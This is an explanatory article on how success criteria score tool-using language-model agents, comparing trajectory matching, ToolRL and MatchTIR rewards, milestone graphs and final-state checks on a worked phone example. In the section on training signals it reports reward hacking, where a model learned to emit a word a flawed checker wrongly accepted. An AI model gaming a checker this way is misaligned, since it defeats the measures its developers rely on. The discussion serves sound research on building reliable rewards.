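# Trajectory matching, milestone graphs and final-state checks as success criteria for tool-using agents

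## What does a success criterion for a tool-using agent decide?

A tool-using agent is a language model that completes tasks by calling programs, such as a travel company's booking system or a phone's calendar and messaging apps. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to run it with. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step.

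A person can judge whether a handful of an agent's attempts succeeded, but developers who test an agent on hundreds of tasks, or train it on many thousands of attempts, use a program to do this. The success criterion is the rule the program uses to turn the record of an attempt into a score. Any mistake in the rule carries over into the test results or, in training, into the agent's behaviour.

### Calls, state and runs

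A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the values to run it with. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a call as a function:

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

When an agent calls tool $d$ with arguments $u$ in state $s$, the tool returns feedback $f$, which may be data, a sentence or an error code, and leaves the system in state $s'$. The state is the contents of the databases and settings behind the tools at a given moment. In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent never sees the state directly and can inspect or alter the databases only by calling tools.

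A read call returns information and leaves the state unchanged, while a write call changes stored data. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) treats every function call as a read or a write on an underlying database. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing electricity grids, classifies tools by comparing the state before and after a call. If any persistent object has changed, the tool is a write tool, even if its name suggests otherwise. Real toolsets mix the two fairly evenly. The retail half of τ-bench has 7 write tools and 8 others, and the airline half has 6 and 7. *AgentAbstain* (2026) puts tools that validate something before a write in a separate class, though they also leave the state unchanged. Because read calls don't change the state, a check that inspects only stored data cannot detect whether the agent made one.

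A run, often called a "trajectory" in the literature, consists of an agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies during one attempt at a task. Benchmark designers choose what ends a run, and that choice can affect whether the agent passes. A τ-bench run ends when the language model simulating the customer closes the conversation. In the environments of *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), the checker starts only when the agent calls a special tool to declare the task complete, so an agent that gets the database exactly right still fails if it never calls that tool.

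### One task and six runs

The running example is a phone with its cellular service switched off. Its owner tells the agent, "Move my dentist reminder to Friday at 3 pm and text Ana that it moved." The agent already knows today's date, so it can turn "Friday" into a date without a tool call. The setting is adapted from the phone-like test environment in *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), where the message tool returns a connection error while cellular service is off and the agent has to work out what to do.

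A reference sequence is a list of tool calls that completes the task. Here it has five:

| Call | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search reminders | read | returns the identifier of the dentist reminder |
| 2. Modify reminder | write | sets its time to Friday, 3 pm |
| 3. Search contacts | read | returns Ana's phone number |
| 4. Turn on cellular service | write | changes the setting from off to on |
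| 5. Send message | write | adds a message to Ana's number |

The order of the calls is only partly fixed. *Prefix Executability* (2026) defines a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments have the right form, the preconditions hold in the current state, and any values carried over from earlier steps are present. Call 2 needs the identifier that call 1 returns. Call 5 needs the number from call 3 and the service that call 4 turns on. So call 1 must precede call 2, and calls 3 and 4 must precede call 5. These constraints allow 20 of the 120 possible orders of the five calls.

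The phone does not enforce all the constraints. Sending a message fails if the service is off, but the message tool accepts any phone number, wherever the agent got it. The example does not require call 2 to happen before the message is sent, though a stricter designer might, since Ana could otherwise read about a move that has not happened yet.

Here are six runs an agent might produce:

| Run | Calls in order | What happens |
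|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | The agent follows the reference. |
| B | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 | The agent makes the same calls in a different order. |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 3, 5 | The first attempt to send fails because the service is off. The agent turns it on, searches contacts again and sends. |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The agent stops before sending. |
| E | 1, 2, 4, 5 | The agent never looks Ana up. It guesses her number, correctly. |
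| F | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | The agent sends the text twice. |

Few phone owners would object to run A or B, and nobody would be content with D. Run C is clumsy but completes the task. Runs E and F are harder to judge. In E, Ana gets her message only because the agent guessed her phone number correctly, and an agent that guesses numbers will eventually text a stranger. In F, the owner gets everything they asked for but is also slightly embarrassed. People can reasonably disagree about whether runs like these succeed, and whoever writes the success criterion decides, often without having considered the case.

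### What a criterion can look at

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a general check that can draw on the task, the starting state, the sequence of actions and feedback, the final state, and the outcome the agent produced. Most criteria use only some of these. Trajectory matching scores a run by how closely its tool calls agree with a reference sequence, under a matching rule that may be strict or lenient about order and extra calls. A milestone graph is a set of events that must occur in the run, with arrows showing which must come before others. ToolSandbox scores runs this way and also defines minefields, which are events that reduce the whole run's score to zero if they occur. A final-state check scores a run only by the state it leaves behind. For example, the WorkBench benchmark compares five sandbox databases with the correct result.

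A final-state check often needs a reference sequence of calls too. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that the designer's sequence produces a target state, and any run that ends in an equivalent state passes, whatever path it took. Specialists have confused this use of a reference with requiring the agent to follow it. Lu and colleagues criticise τ-bench for requiring the agent to match a single predetermined sequence, with no room for correcting errors. But τ-bench compares final databases, and Yao and colleagues state that the agent may make various read calls along the way. Their annotations list only the write calls of each task, plus any facts the agent must tell the customer.

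Criteria also differ in whether they return a binary or a graded reward. A binary reward is 0 or 1, while a graded reward can take values in between, so an agent that did four of five things right may score higher than one that did nothing.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A success criterion makes a false acceptance when it passes a run that actually failed, and a false rejection when it fails a run that actually succeeded. Much of the literature calls these false positives and false negatives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measures false acceptances as a share of all truly incorrect attempts, and false rejections as a share of all truly correct ones.

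These definitions depend on whether a run truly succeeded, which in practice people judge by reading it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts' judgments differed from the official verdicts on 92 runs, or 18.5%. Two of the benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so this figure doesn't reflect fixed rules alone. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that checks the database and some of what the agent says, the experts judged 11 of 112 verdicts wrong, with 8 false rejections and 3 false acceptances.

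In one of the false rejections, a customer cancelling two flight reservations asked what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the expected state and correctly answered $708. The checker rejected the run because the answer did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer had just asked to cancel. In one of the false acceptances, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. This left the database unchanged, which matched the expected state, so the run passed.

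In an extreme version of that second case, an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In some of these tasks the right response is to refuse, for instance when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, a little over 4%. Both retail figures are small, but the airline figure is high enough that a weak agent's score on those tasks is little evidence of its competence.

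Yao and colleagues warned in their original paper that a full score might be necessary for success but was not sufficient. For example, an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The store's policy forbids this, but the final database is the same whether or not the agent gets confirmation.

### From a score to a training signal

A wrong verdict distorts the measured score when an agent is being tested, but it changes the agent itself during training. Models usually learn from scores through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A widely used variant is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) applies the same formula to function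 calling.

GRPO starts by sampling a group of $G$ runs of the same task from the current model. The success criterion gives each a score $r_i$. The method then computes an advantage $A_i$ for each run, which is its score minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the run's output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Two other terms in the training objective limit how far a single update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a fixed reference version. Older methods trained a second model, often of similar size, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question.

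Suppose eight runs of a task get binary scores and two of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing run an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing run about −0.58. If six pass, the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73, so runs with the rarer outcome get a stronger training signal in both cases. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

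The formula has two less obvious consequences for anyone designing a criterion. In its basic form it gives every token (word fragment) of an output the same advantage, so a pointless call in a passing run gets the same encouragement as the calls that did the work. And dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Four runs scoring 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 yield exactly the same advantages as four runs scoring 0, 0, 0 and 1. A half-finished run that stands out from worse company is therefore reinforced as hard as a complete success among failures. Under a graded reward, what matters is how the criterion ranks and spaces the runs within a group. (A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division, and there the scale does count.)

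Nothing in the procedure compares the score with the truth, so GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi put it, amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false acceptances. The harm depends on the kind of error. If a checker errs at random, with false-acceptance rate $\rho^+$ and false-rejection rate $\rho^-$, the learning signal is multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. Dividing by the standard deviation then adds a further factor. With rates of 10% and 30%, 60% of the signal is left before that division, and training mostly takes longer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi's survey covers, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

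Errors that the model can learn to trigger, however, can ruin training. In another experiment from the survey, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. This can happen even if the model has no access to the checker's code, as long as it makes enough attempts to produce the trigger by chance and be rewarded for it.

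Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. For agents that work through tools, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers but no study of how the checkers' errors affect training. The more worrying pattern is still more likely to carry over to these agents, because a fixed program applied to stored data and logged calls makes the same error on every run of the same kind, rather than erring at random.

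## How is a run compared with a reference sequence of calls?

Trajectory matching needs a rule for deciding whether a call the agent made is the same as one in the reference, and a rule for handling sequences with missing, added or out-of-order calls. The sequence rules are simpler, and most toolkits for testing agents offer some version of them.

### Matching rules for sequences

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation of a commercial testing service, defines these rules:

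- **Exact match** is 1 if the run has the same calls as the reference in the same order and nothing else. Otherwise it is 0.
- **In-order match** is 1 if the run contains all the reference calls in the reference order. Extra calls may come in between.
- **Any-order match** is 1 if the run contains all the reference calls in whatever order, again with extras allowed.
- **Precision** is the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference.
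- **Recall** is the share of the reference's calls that also appear in the run.

The table below shows the results of applying them to the six runs of the dentist task, assuming that every call has the same arguments as its counterpart in the reference, including the wording of the text to Ana.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (follows the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
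| B (different order) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (failed send, then recovery) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (never sends) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| E (guesses the number) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| F (sends twice) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Precision can't distinguish these runs. Every call in every run appears in the reference, and Google Cloud's definition counts a repeated call each time it occurs, so every run scores 1. If each reference call could match only one call in the run, C would drop to 5/7 and F to 5/6. Recall weights every reference call equally, so D and E get the same score, although Ana never gets her text in D and the agent only skipped a lookup in E.

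The names of these rules are not standard. The strict mode in the testing library of LangChain, a maker of agent software, compares messages as well as tool calls. *UniACE* (2026), which rewrites the rules of a well-known leaderboard as instructions for a language-model judge, requires the number of calls to match exactly, so the second text in run F would be enough to fail the run. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* also uses a language model as the judge and gives it helper tools for exact, in-order and any-order matching. A sample rubric for the evaluator gives half credit for the right tools in the wrong order. To interpret a score of 85% on "exact match", a reader needs to know which of these rules the testers used and what they counted as the same call.

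### When are two calls the same?

In one of Google Cloud's sample records, the reference call switches off `device_2`, but the agent's call switches off `device_3`, the wrong device. These calls differ by only one character. Two other calls can differ in spacing or argument order and still do the same thing. Comparing calls as strings of text would fail both pairs, even though only the first contains a real error.

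Checkers usually parse each call into a syntax tree, with the tool's name at the root and a branch for each argument that ends in its value. They then compare the trees, which ignores differences in punctuation and spacing. *Gorilla* (2023), an early model trained to write calls to machine-learning libraries, came with a checker that tested whether the model's call was a sub-tree of a known reference call. It compared only selected arguments, such as the name of the model to load. It counted a call that matched nothing in the dataset as a hallucination, and treated wrong use of a real tool as a separate kind of error.

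Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, built a much larger benchmark around tree comparison, partly because the method scales easily to thousands of functions. In its single-turn part, a user makes one request and the model answers with one or more calls. The tool's name must match the reference exactly. The order and formatting of the arguments don't matter, but their types do, so a number in quotation marks doesn't count as a number (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026). *Reasoning through Exploration* adds that the elements of a list must be in the right order, and that an answer that needs several calls fails if any one is wrong.

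The order of the calls doesn't matter in this part of BFCL. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that no call uses another's output. A custom checker for these tasks can therefore put the run and the reference into the same form before comparing them. The checker in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) sorts the argument names, puts numbers into a standard form and sorts the calls wherever order is irrelevant, after which a plain comparison is enough.

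Optional arguments are harder to compare. If a tool searches ten contacts by default, a call that asks for ten and a call that omits the limit do the same thing but have different trees. A checker that has only the reference cannot determine that this difference is harmless. According to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), BFCL's check uses the function's definition as well as the reference answer, so it has access to the list of required arguments. As was common before 2025, *Granite* reported separate scores for tool names and for arguments, along with a strict check of the whole sequence.

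Free-text arguments are the hardest to compare. A message telling Ana that the dentist reminder has moved could be worded well in dozens of ways, but the reference contains only one. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of 109 conversations, gives graded credit for text values and all-or-nothing credit for every other type. This helps with messages, but identifiers such as `device_2` and `device_3` are also text values, and many text-similarity measures would rate them as nearly identical. A designer probably has to decide for each argument whether its value may differ from the reference.

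### Partial credit: ToolRL's reward

Under any of the binary rules, a model early in training may get no call completely right. Every run in a GRPO group then scores 0, and the model learns nothing. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward that gives credit for the correct parts of a call.

Let $G$ be the set of reference calls and $P$ the set of calls the model made, with $N_G$ and $N_P$ the sets of tool names in each. The reward pairs each reference call $G_j$ with one of the model's calls, written $P_j$ here, and adds up three scores:

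$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{G_j \in G} \frac{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cap \text{keys}(P_j)|}{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cup \text{keys}(P_j)|}$$

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \big|\{\, k \in \text{keys}(G_j) : P_j[k] = G_j[k] \,\}\big|$$

The name score is the overlap between the two sets of tool names. The parameter score does the same for argument names, call by call, where $\text{keys}$ means the argument names of a call. The value score adds one point for every argument in the reference whose value the model got right. The highest possible total is

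$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{G_j \in G} |\text{keys}(G_j)|$$

The program searches for the pairing with the highest total, $R_{\max}$, and rescales it to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

A format reward adds 1 if the output has the required markers for thoughts, calls and replies in the right order, so the final reward lies between −3 and 4.

The formula does not depend on the order of the calls. Calls with more arguments carry more weight, and an unnecessary optional argument slightly lowers the parameter score but does not affect the value score.

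Now take run A with a single mistake: the agent sets the reminder to 3 am instead of 3 pm. Suppose the two searches and the cellular switch take one argument each, while modifying a reminder and sending a message take two each. That makes seven arguments, so $S_{\max} = 1 + 5 + 7 = 13$. The wrong time costs one point, which gives

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{12}{13} - 3 \approx 2.54$$

With the format reward, the run scores about 3.54 out of 4. It scores 0 on exact, in-order and any-order match, and 0.8 on recall.

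The phone's owner would prefer the exact-match result here, since a reminder at 3 am is not much use. Run E leaves the reminder and the message exactly as the owner wanted, but it lacks the contact search, so its total is 0.8 + 4 + 6 = 10.8 out of 13 and its correctness reward is about 1.98. If GRPO compared just these two runs, it would reinforce the one with the wrong time.

Qian and colleagues, however, cut multi-step runs into single steps, put the earlier dialogue into the prompt and scored only the next step, not the whole run. The step with the wrong time then earns 3 of a possible 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which gives a correctness reward of 1.5. The other steps get the full reward of 3, so the mistake stands out more than it would in a score for the whole run.

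#### Training and results

Qian and colleagues trained four small open models with GRPO on 4,000 examples. Half came from a general tool-use dataset that includes cases where the model should simply reply. A quarter came from a dataset with randomized tool and argument names, which forces the model to read the descriptions, and the last quarter came from a dataset with requests that need one or several calls. They trained for 15 epochs on two GPUs per run, sampled four responses per prompt, and dropped the term that keeps the model near its starting point. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models to imitate worked solutions to the same examples.

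| Model | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, imitation | BFCL, ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |

The Qwen models show clear gains over imitation, but Llama shows none. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved slightly, from 69.6% to 72.0%, on questions it answered by searching the web. These were scored only on the final answer, which was never part of the reward.

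The results are much weaker on the multi-turn part of BFCL. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 4.3% to 18.1%, but the other three stayed below 4%. This isn't surprising, since the models were trained on isolated steps. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7-billion model with the same reward and data and got 57.7% overall, close to the original figure, but only 11.3% on the multi-turn part.

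GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so their range from −3 to 3 makes a difference only when the responses in a group also differ in format. When Qian and colleagues shrank the range to match the format reward's weight, the smallest Qwen model's BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 39.5%, while the 3-billion-parameter model lost about one point. Models trained with coarser versions of the reward, which required exact agreement on more of the call at once, also tended to score lower.

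#### Credit for the wrong tool

Liu and colleagues found that a call to the wrong tool can still earn credit for its arguments, because the formula scores names and arguments independently and adds the results.

Suppose the next step is to turn on cellular service with the argument `on = true`, and the model turns on Wi-Fi with `on = true` instead. It gets 0 for the tool name, 1 for the argument name and 1 for the value. Two points out of three give a correctness reward of +1. The model would get the same reward for choosing the right tool but passing `on = false`.

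*MATCH* instead makes each check depend on passing the one before. A call scores 0.4 if the tool's name is right, another 0.3 if the argument names also match exactly, and another 0.3 if all the values do too. The Wi-Fi call therefore scores 0, and the call with the wrong value scores 0.7. This gives less detail within a call, because one wrong value out of ten lowers the score as much as ten wrong values.

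### From one score per run to one reward per turn: MatchTIR

When ToolRL's formula scores a whole run, GRPO gives every call in it the same advantage, including the bad ones. *MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses matching to compute a separate reward for each turn, meaning one round of thinking, calling tools and reading the replies.

**The table of similarities.** For a run with $m$ calls and a reference with $n$, the method builds an $m \times n$ table. The entry for predicted call $i$ and reference call $j$ is

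$$S_{ij} = S_{tn} \cdot \frac{S_{tn} + S_{pn} + S_{pc}}{2 + |N_{g_j}|}$$

Here $S_{tn}$ is 1 if the tool names match and 0 if they don't, $S_{pn}$ is the overlap of the argument names, $S_{pc}$ is the number of correct values, and $|N_{g_j}|$ is the number of arguments in the reference call. Multiplying by $S_{tn}$ makes the entry zero whenever the tool is wrong, which removes the flaw that Liu and colleagues found in ToolRL. The reminder set to 3 am has a similarity of (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 to its reference call.

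If these similarities were used directly as rewards, an agent could earn more by repeating a good call. The hard version of MatchTIR therefore pairs each reference call with at most one call in the run. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. A paired call gets its similarity as its reward, and an unpaired call gets a penalty $-\lambda$, which was zero in the main experiments.

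The soft version uses optimal transport. It divides a total weight of 1 among the calls in the run, does the same for the reference calls, and then moves the weight from the run to the reference in the way that best favors similar calls. If $Z_{ij}$ is the weight moved from call $i$ to reference call $j$, the reward for call $i$ is $\sum_j Z_{ij} S_{ij}$, so several attempts at the same step can share the credit.

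A turn's reward is the average reward of its calls. The last turn, in which the agent answers, gets a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap between its answer and the correct one. The method computes two advantages from these rewards. One compares the run's total reward with the totals of the other runs in its group. The other compares the rewards from a given turn onward, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn, with those of other runs at the same turn. Every token in the turn gets the sum of the two advantages.

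Qu and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to find the usual building material of a certain town. The agent first uses the right tool to look for a castle, but gets two of the three values wrong. Two turns later, it makes the same call correctly. The first attempt has a similarity of 0.6 to the reference call, but the later one has a similarity of 1 and is matched to the reference instead. The hard version therefore gives the first attempt 0 and all five correct calls 1.0. The soft version gives the first attempt 0.025 and the others between 0.158 and 0.167.

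The matching is based only on the calls, not on the tools' replies. In run C the agent sends the same text twice, and only the second attempt gets through. Both attempts are equally similar to the reference call, so the hard version may well match the reference call to the failed attempt.

#### What the ablations found

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 2,200 automatically built tool environments, with 16 runs per question. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter model on test questions from the same source. Each score averages three measures: sub-questions solved per call, the share of sub-questions solved, and a combination of the two. Before this training, the model scored 31.5.

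| Advantage computed over | Reward for the answer only | Reward for calls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 34.6 | 36.2 | 36.9 |
| Each turn | not reported | 34.5 | 36.4 |
| The whole run and each turn | not reported | 37.0 | 39.3 |

Rewarding the calls helped more than rewarding the answer, and rewarding both worked best. The test set has only 200 questions, so differences of about a point mean little. The increase from 34.6 to 39.3 is more convincing, especially because the full method also beat answer-only training by about 5 points on each of two benchmarks from other sources.

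Hard matching scored 39.3 and soft matching 36.6. Qu and colleagues suggest that soft matching rewards nearly correct calls that would fail when run. That may be right, but the two versions also weigh the answer differently relative to the calls. Five perfect calls earn 5 points under hard matching and at most 1 under soft matching, while the answer is worth at most 1 in both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

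Raising the penalty for unmatched calls led the agent to make fewer calls, but it also solved slightly fewer sub-questions. Even without a penalty, the trained 8-billion-parameter model made 1,373 calls on the test questions, compared with 1,593 for the untrained model, and the share of successful calls rose from 19% to 28%. The score improved most on questions that need 8 to 11 calls, rising from 34.9 to 49.2.

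### What a check of the final answer misses

Matching is useful for diagnosis as well as training. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,228 working tools from areas such as travel, finance and music, and 5,670 requests with reference sequences of three to more than ten calls. Some requests need independent calls, and these come in a simple version that states what the user wants and a hard version that only implies it. Other requests need chains in which each call uses the previous result.

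The benchmark reports the final answer's accuracy next to several measures of the run. Its exact match compares tool names only. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent used, and a separate score covers the arguments. These are results on the hard requests for four models from 2025, all since superseded:

| Model | Exact match | Inclusion | Arguments | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
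| Claude 4 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.458 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.448 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.380 |

DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 are practically tied when judged only by their answers. But DeepSeek picked all the tools it needed and no others on 44% of the requests, compared with 32% for Kimi, even though both found about two thirds of the tools they needed.

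GPT-5 mini is the strangest case, with more than twice as many correct answers as correct tool sets. He et al. note that a model can sometimes answer from memory even after calling the wrong tools, which a check of the answer would not reveal. Some of these runs may also have used a suitable set of tools that the reference doesn't list. The designers removed tools with duplicate functions to make this less likely, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

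Reading the failed runs revealed mistakes that can't be identified from a wrong answer alone. Models confused similar tools, such as the search functions of two music services. They chose tools by their descriptions without checking whether the arguments fit. One model, when asked about Zurich's airport, also fetched the codes of every airport in the world. The extra call may not affect the answer, but it costs money.

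### The case for matching

Matching takes little compute because the program only compares a few names and values, with no second model to act as judge and no database to inspect. It also doesn't need an environment that resets to the same starting state before every attempt, which matters when GRPO samples 4 or 16 attempts at each task. ToolRL's training needed only a file of examples with the correct next call. Matching also gives feedback on every call, while a check at the end gives one result for the whole run.

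Comparing a run with reference calls also works for tasks that don't change any stored data. If a phone's owner asks when their dentist appointment is, the data look the same whether the agent searched the reminders or made up a time. A matching rule can at least require the search. BFCL's multi-turn part does something similar for requests that only ask for information, checking the agent's calls against the shortest paths that would produce the result.

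*Evaluation Criteria*, the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends matching for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't changed an agent's behaviour on known cases. It also recommends matching for fixed workflows and for tasks where a small deviation could do real damage. In all these cases, somebody has already decided how to do the task, so the usual objection that matching penalises good alternatives is much weaker.

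Training on single steps doesn't require the tools to answer the agent's calls, but it can make the model worse. When Qu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single steps with ToolRL's reward, its score on their test questions fell from 31.5 to 29.2. Splitting each run into one example per step, so that the model saw as much material as in multi-turn training, gave 28.4. Training on whole runs with the same reward, which does require the tools to answer, gave 34.4. These results come from one model and one small test set, but ToolRL's own poor multi-turn results are consistent with them.

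Someone also has to supply the reference sequence. A designer can usually write down a correct one for a phone or a booking system. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work for open-ended research, where many different searches could lead to a good answer and nobody can say in advance which ones the agent should make.

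## How does a milestone graph score a run?

A milestone graph requires only the events that every good run must include, so it gives the agent more ways to complete the task than a reference sequence does. ToolSandbox, which Lu and colleagues built at Apple in 2024 to test finished models, scores runs with these graphs. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) later used milestones as a training reward in GRPO.

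### The test environment

ToolSandbox has 34 tools in 11 areas, including contacts, messages, reminders, maps and weather. The tools are Python functions, and 44% of them read, change or depend on shared state. The four most important settings are cellular service, Wi-Fi, location service and low battery mode. The message tool needs cellular service, which the agent can't turn on while low battery mode is on, so an agent may have to resolve two errors before it can send a text, although the user's request mentions neither setting.

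A simulated user, the agent and an execution environment that runs the tools send each other messages, and the recipient of each message acts next. At every turn, the program saves a snapshot of all the databases and the conversation so far, and it logs the name, input and output of each tool called. This lets the scorer inspect any turn of the run, not just the last.

GPT-4o plays the user and ends the conversation when it judges the task complete or hopeless. When its prompt gave only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4% of runs and broke its instructions in 6.2%. Lu and colleagues then added a sample dialogue and a description of what the user does and doesn't know, which cut the rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. About 8% of runs still contain an error by the simulated user, and the scoring method has no way to adjust the agent's score for it.

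### Four milestones for one text message

Lu and colleagues' main example resembles the texting half of run C: the agent turns on cellular service only after its first attempt to send has failed. The task has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls the contact search with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
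4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent may search the contacts before or after turning on the service. Its failed attempt to send doesn't lower its score, because no milestone rules out failed attempts. But that attempt can't count as milestone 3, since the service was still off.

### Finding the best match

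Each milestone has a similarity measure, which compares it with a snapshot and returns a number from 0 to 1. The scorer has to decide which snapshot to compare with which milestone. It considers every assignment of milestones to snapshots that respects the arrows and keeps the one with the highest average:

$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_{f} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

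Here $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the milestones and $f(v_i)$ is the snapshot assigned to milestone $v_i$. The search takes little compute. A ToolSandbox run with GPT-4o takes about 14 turns on average, so five milestones allow at most about 540,000 assignments before the arrows rule some out.

ToolSandbox's scorer has to search the whole run because its similarities are graded. A snapshot that matches a milestone at 0.6 may have a better match three turns later. *CRAB* (2024), another benchmark, also uses a graph of key states, but each state is either reached or not. Its program can therefore mark a node complete as soon as the node's condition becomes true, and it reports the share of nodes completed. *What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (2025) scores runs in much the same way.

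For the dentist task, a designer could take the four milestones above and add a fifth, that the reminders database shows the dentist reminder at 3 pm on Friday. This one needs no arrows. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the six runs score as follows:

| Run | Reminder moved | Service on | Contacts searched | Send called | Message stored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (follows the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
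| B (different order) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (failed send, then recovery) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (never sends) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E (guesses the number) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| F (sends twice) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Run D now scores lower than run E, whereas both scored 0.8 on recall. This ranking is more sensible, but it comes from the designer's choice to assign two milestones to sending the text, one for the call and one for the stored message. The average weights every milestone equally, so an agent that sends the text but forgets the reminder gets 0.8 and one that only moves the reminder gets 0.2, although the phone's owner would probably consider the job half done in both cases.

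Because the scorer takes the best snapshot, an agent that moves the reminder to Friday and later moves it to Saturday by mistake can still get full credit for the earlier snapshot. To prevent this, the designer has to add a condition to the graph.

### How similar is a snapshot to a milestone?

A milestone about stored data specifies a target, such as a row in the message database with a certain phone number and text. The designer picks a similarity function for each column. Settings such as cellular service need an exact match. ToolSandbox compares message text using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It compares tool calls by their syntax trees, much as BFCL does.

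The scorer combines the columns of a row with a geometric mean. For $C$ columns with similarities $s_1, \dots, s_C$, the similarity of the row is

$$d = (s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_C)^{1/C}$$

Suppose the target text is "The dentist reminder moved to Friday" and the agent writes "The dentist reminder is now Friday". Both have six words and share four in order, so ROUGE-L gives 0.67. With the right phone number, the row scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0.67} \approx 0.82$. With the wrong number, it scores $\sqrt{0 \times 0.67} = 0$, where an ordinary average would have given 0.33. Lu and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a zero in a column that must be right makes the whole row score zero.

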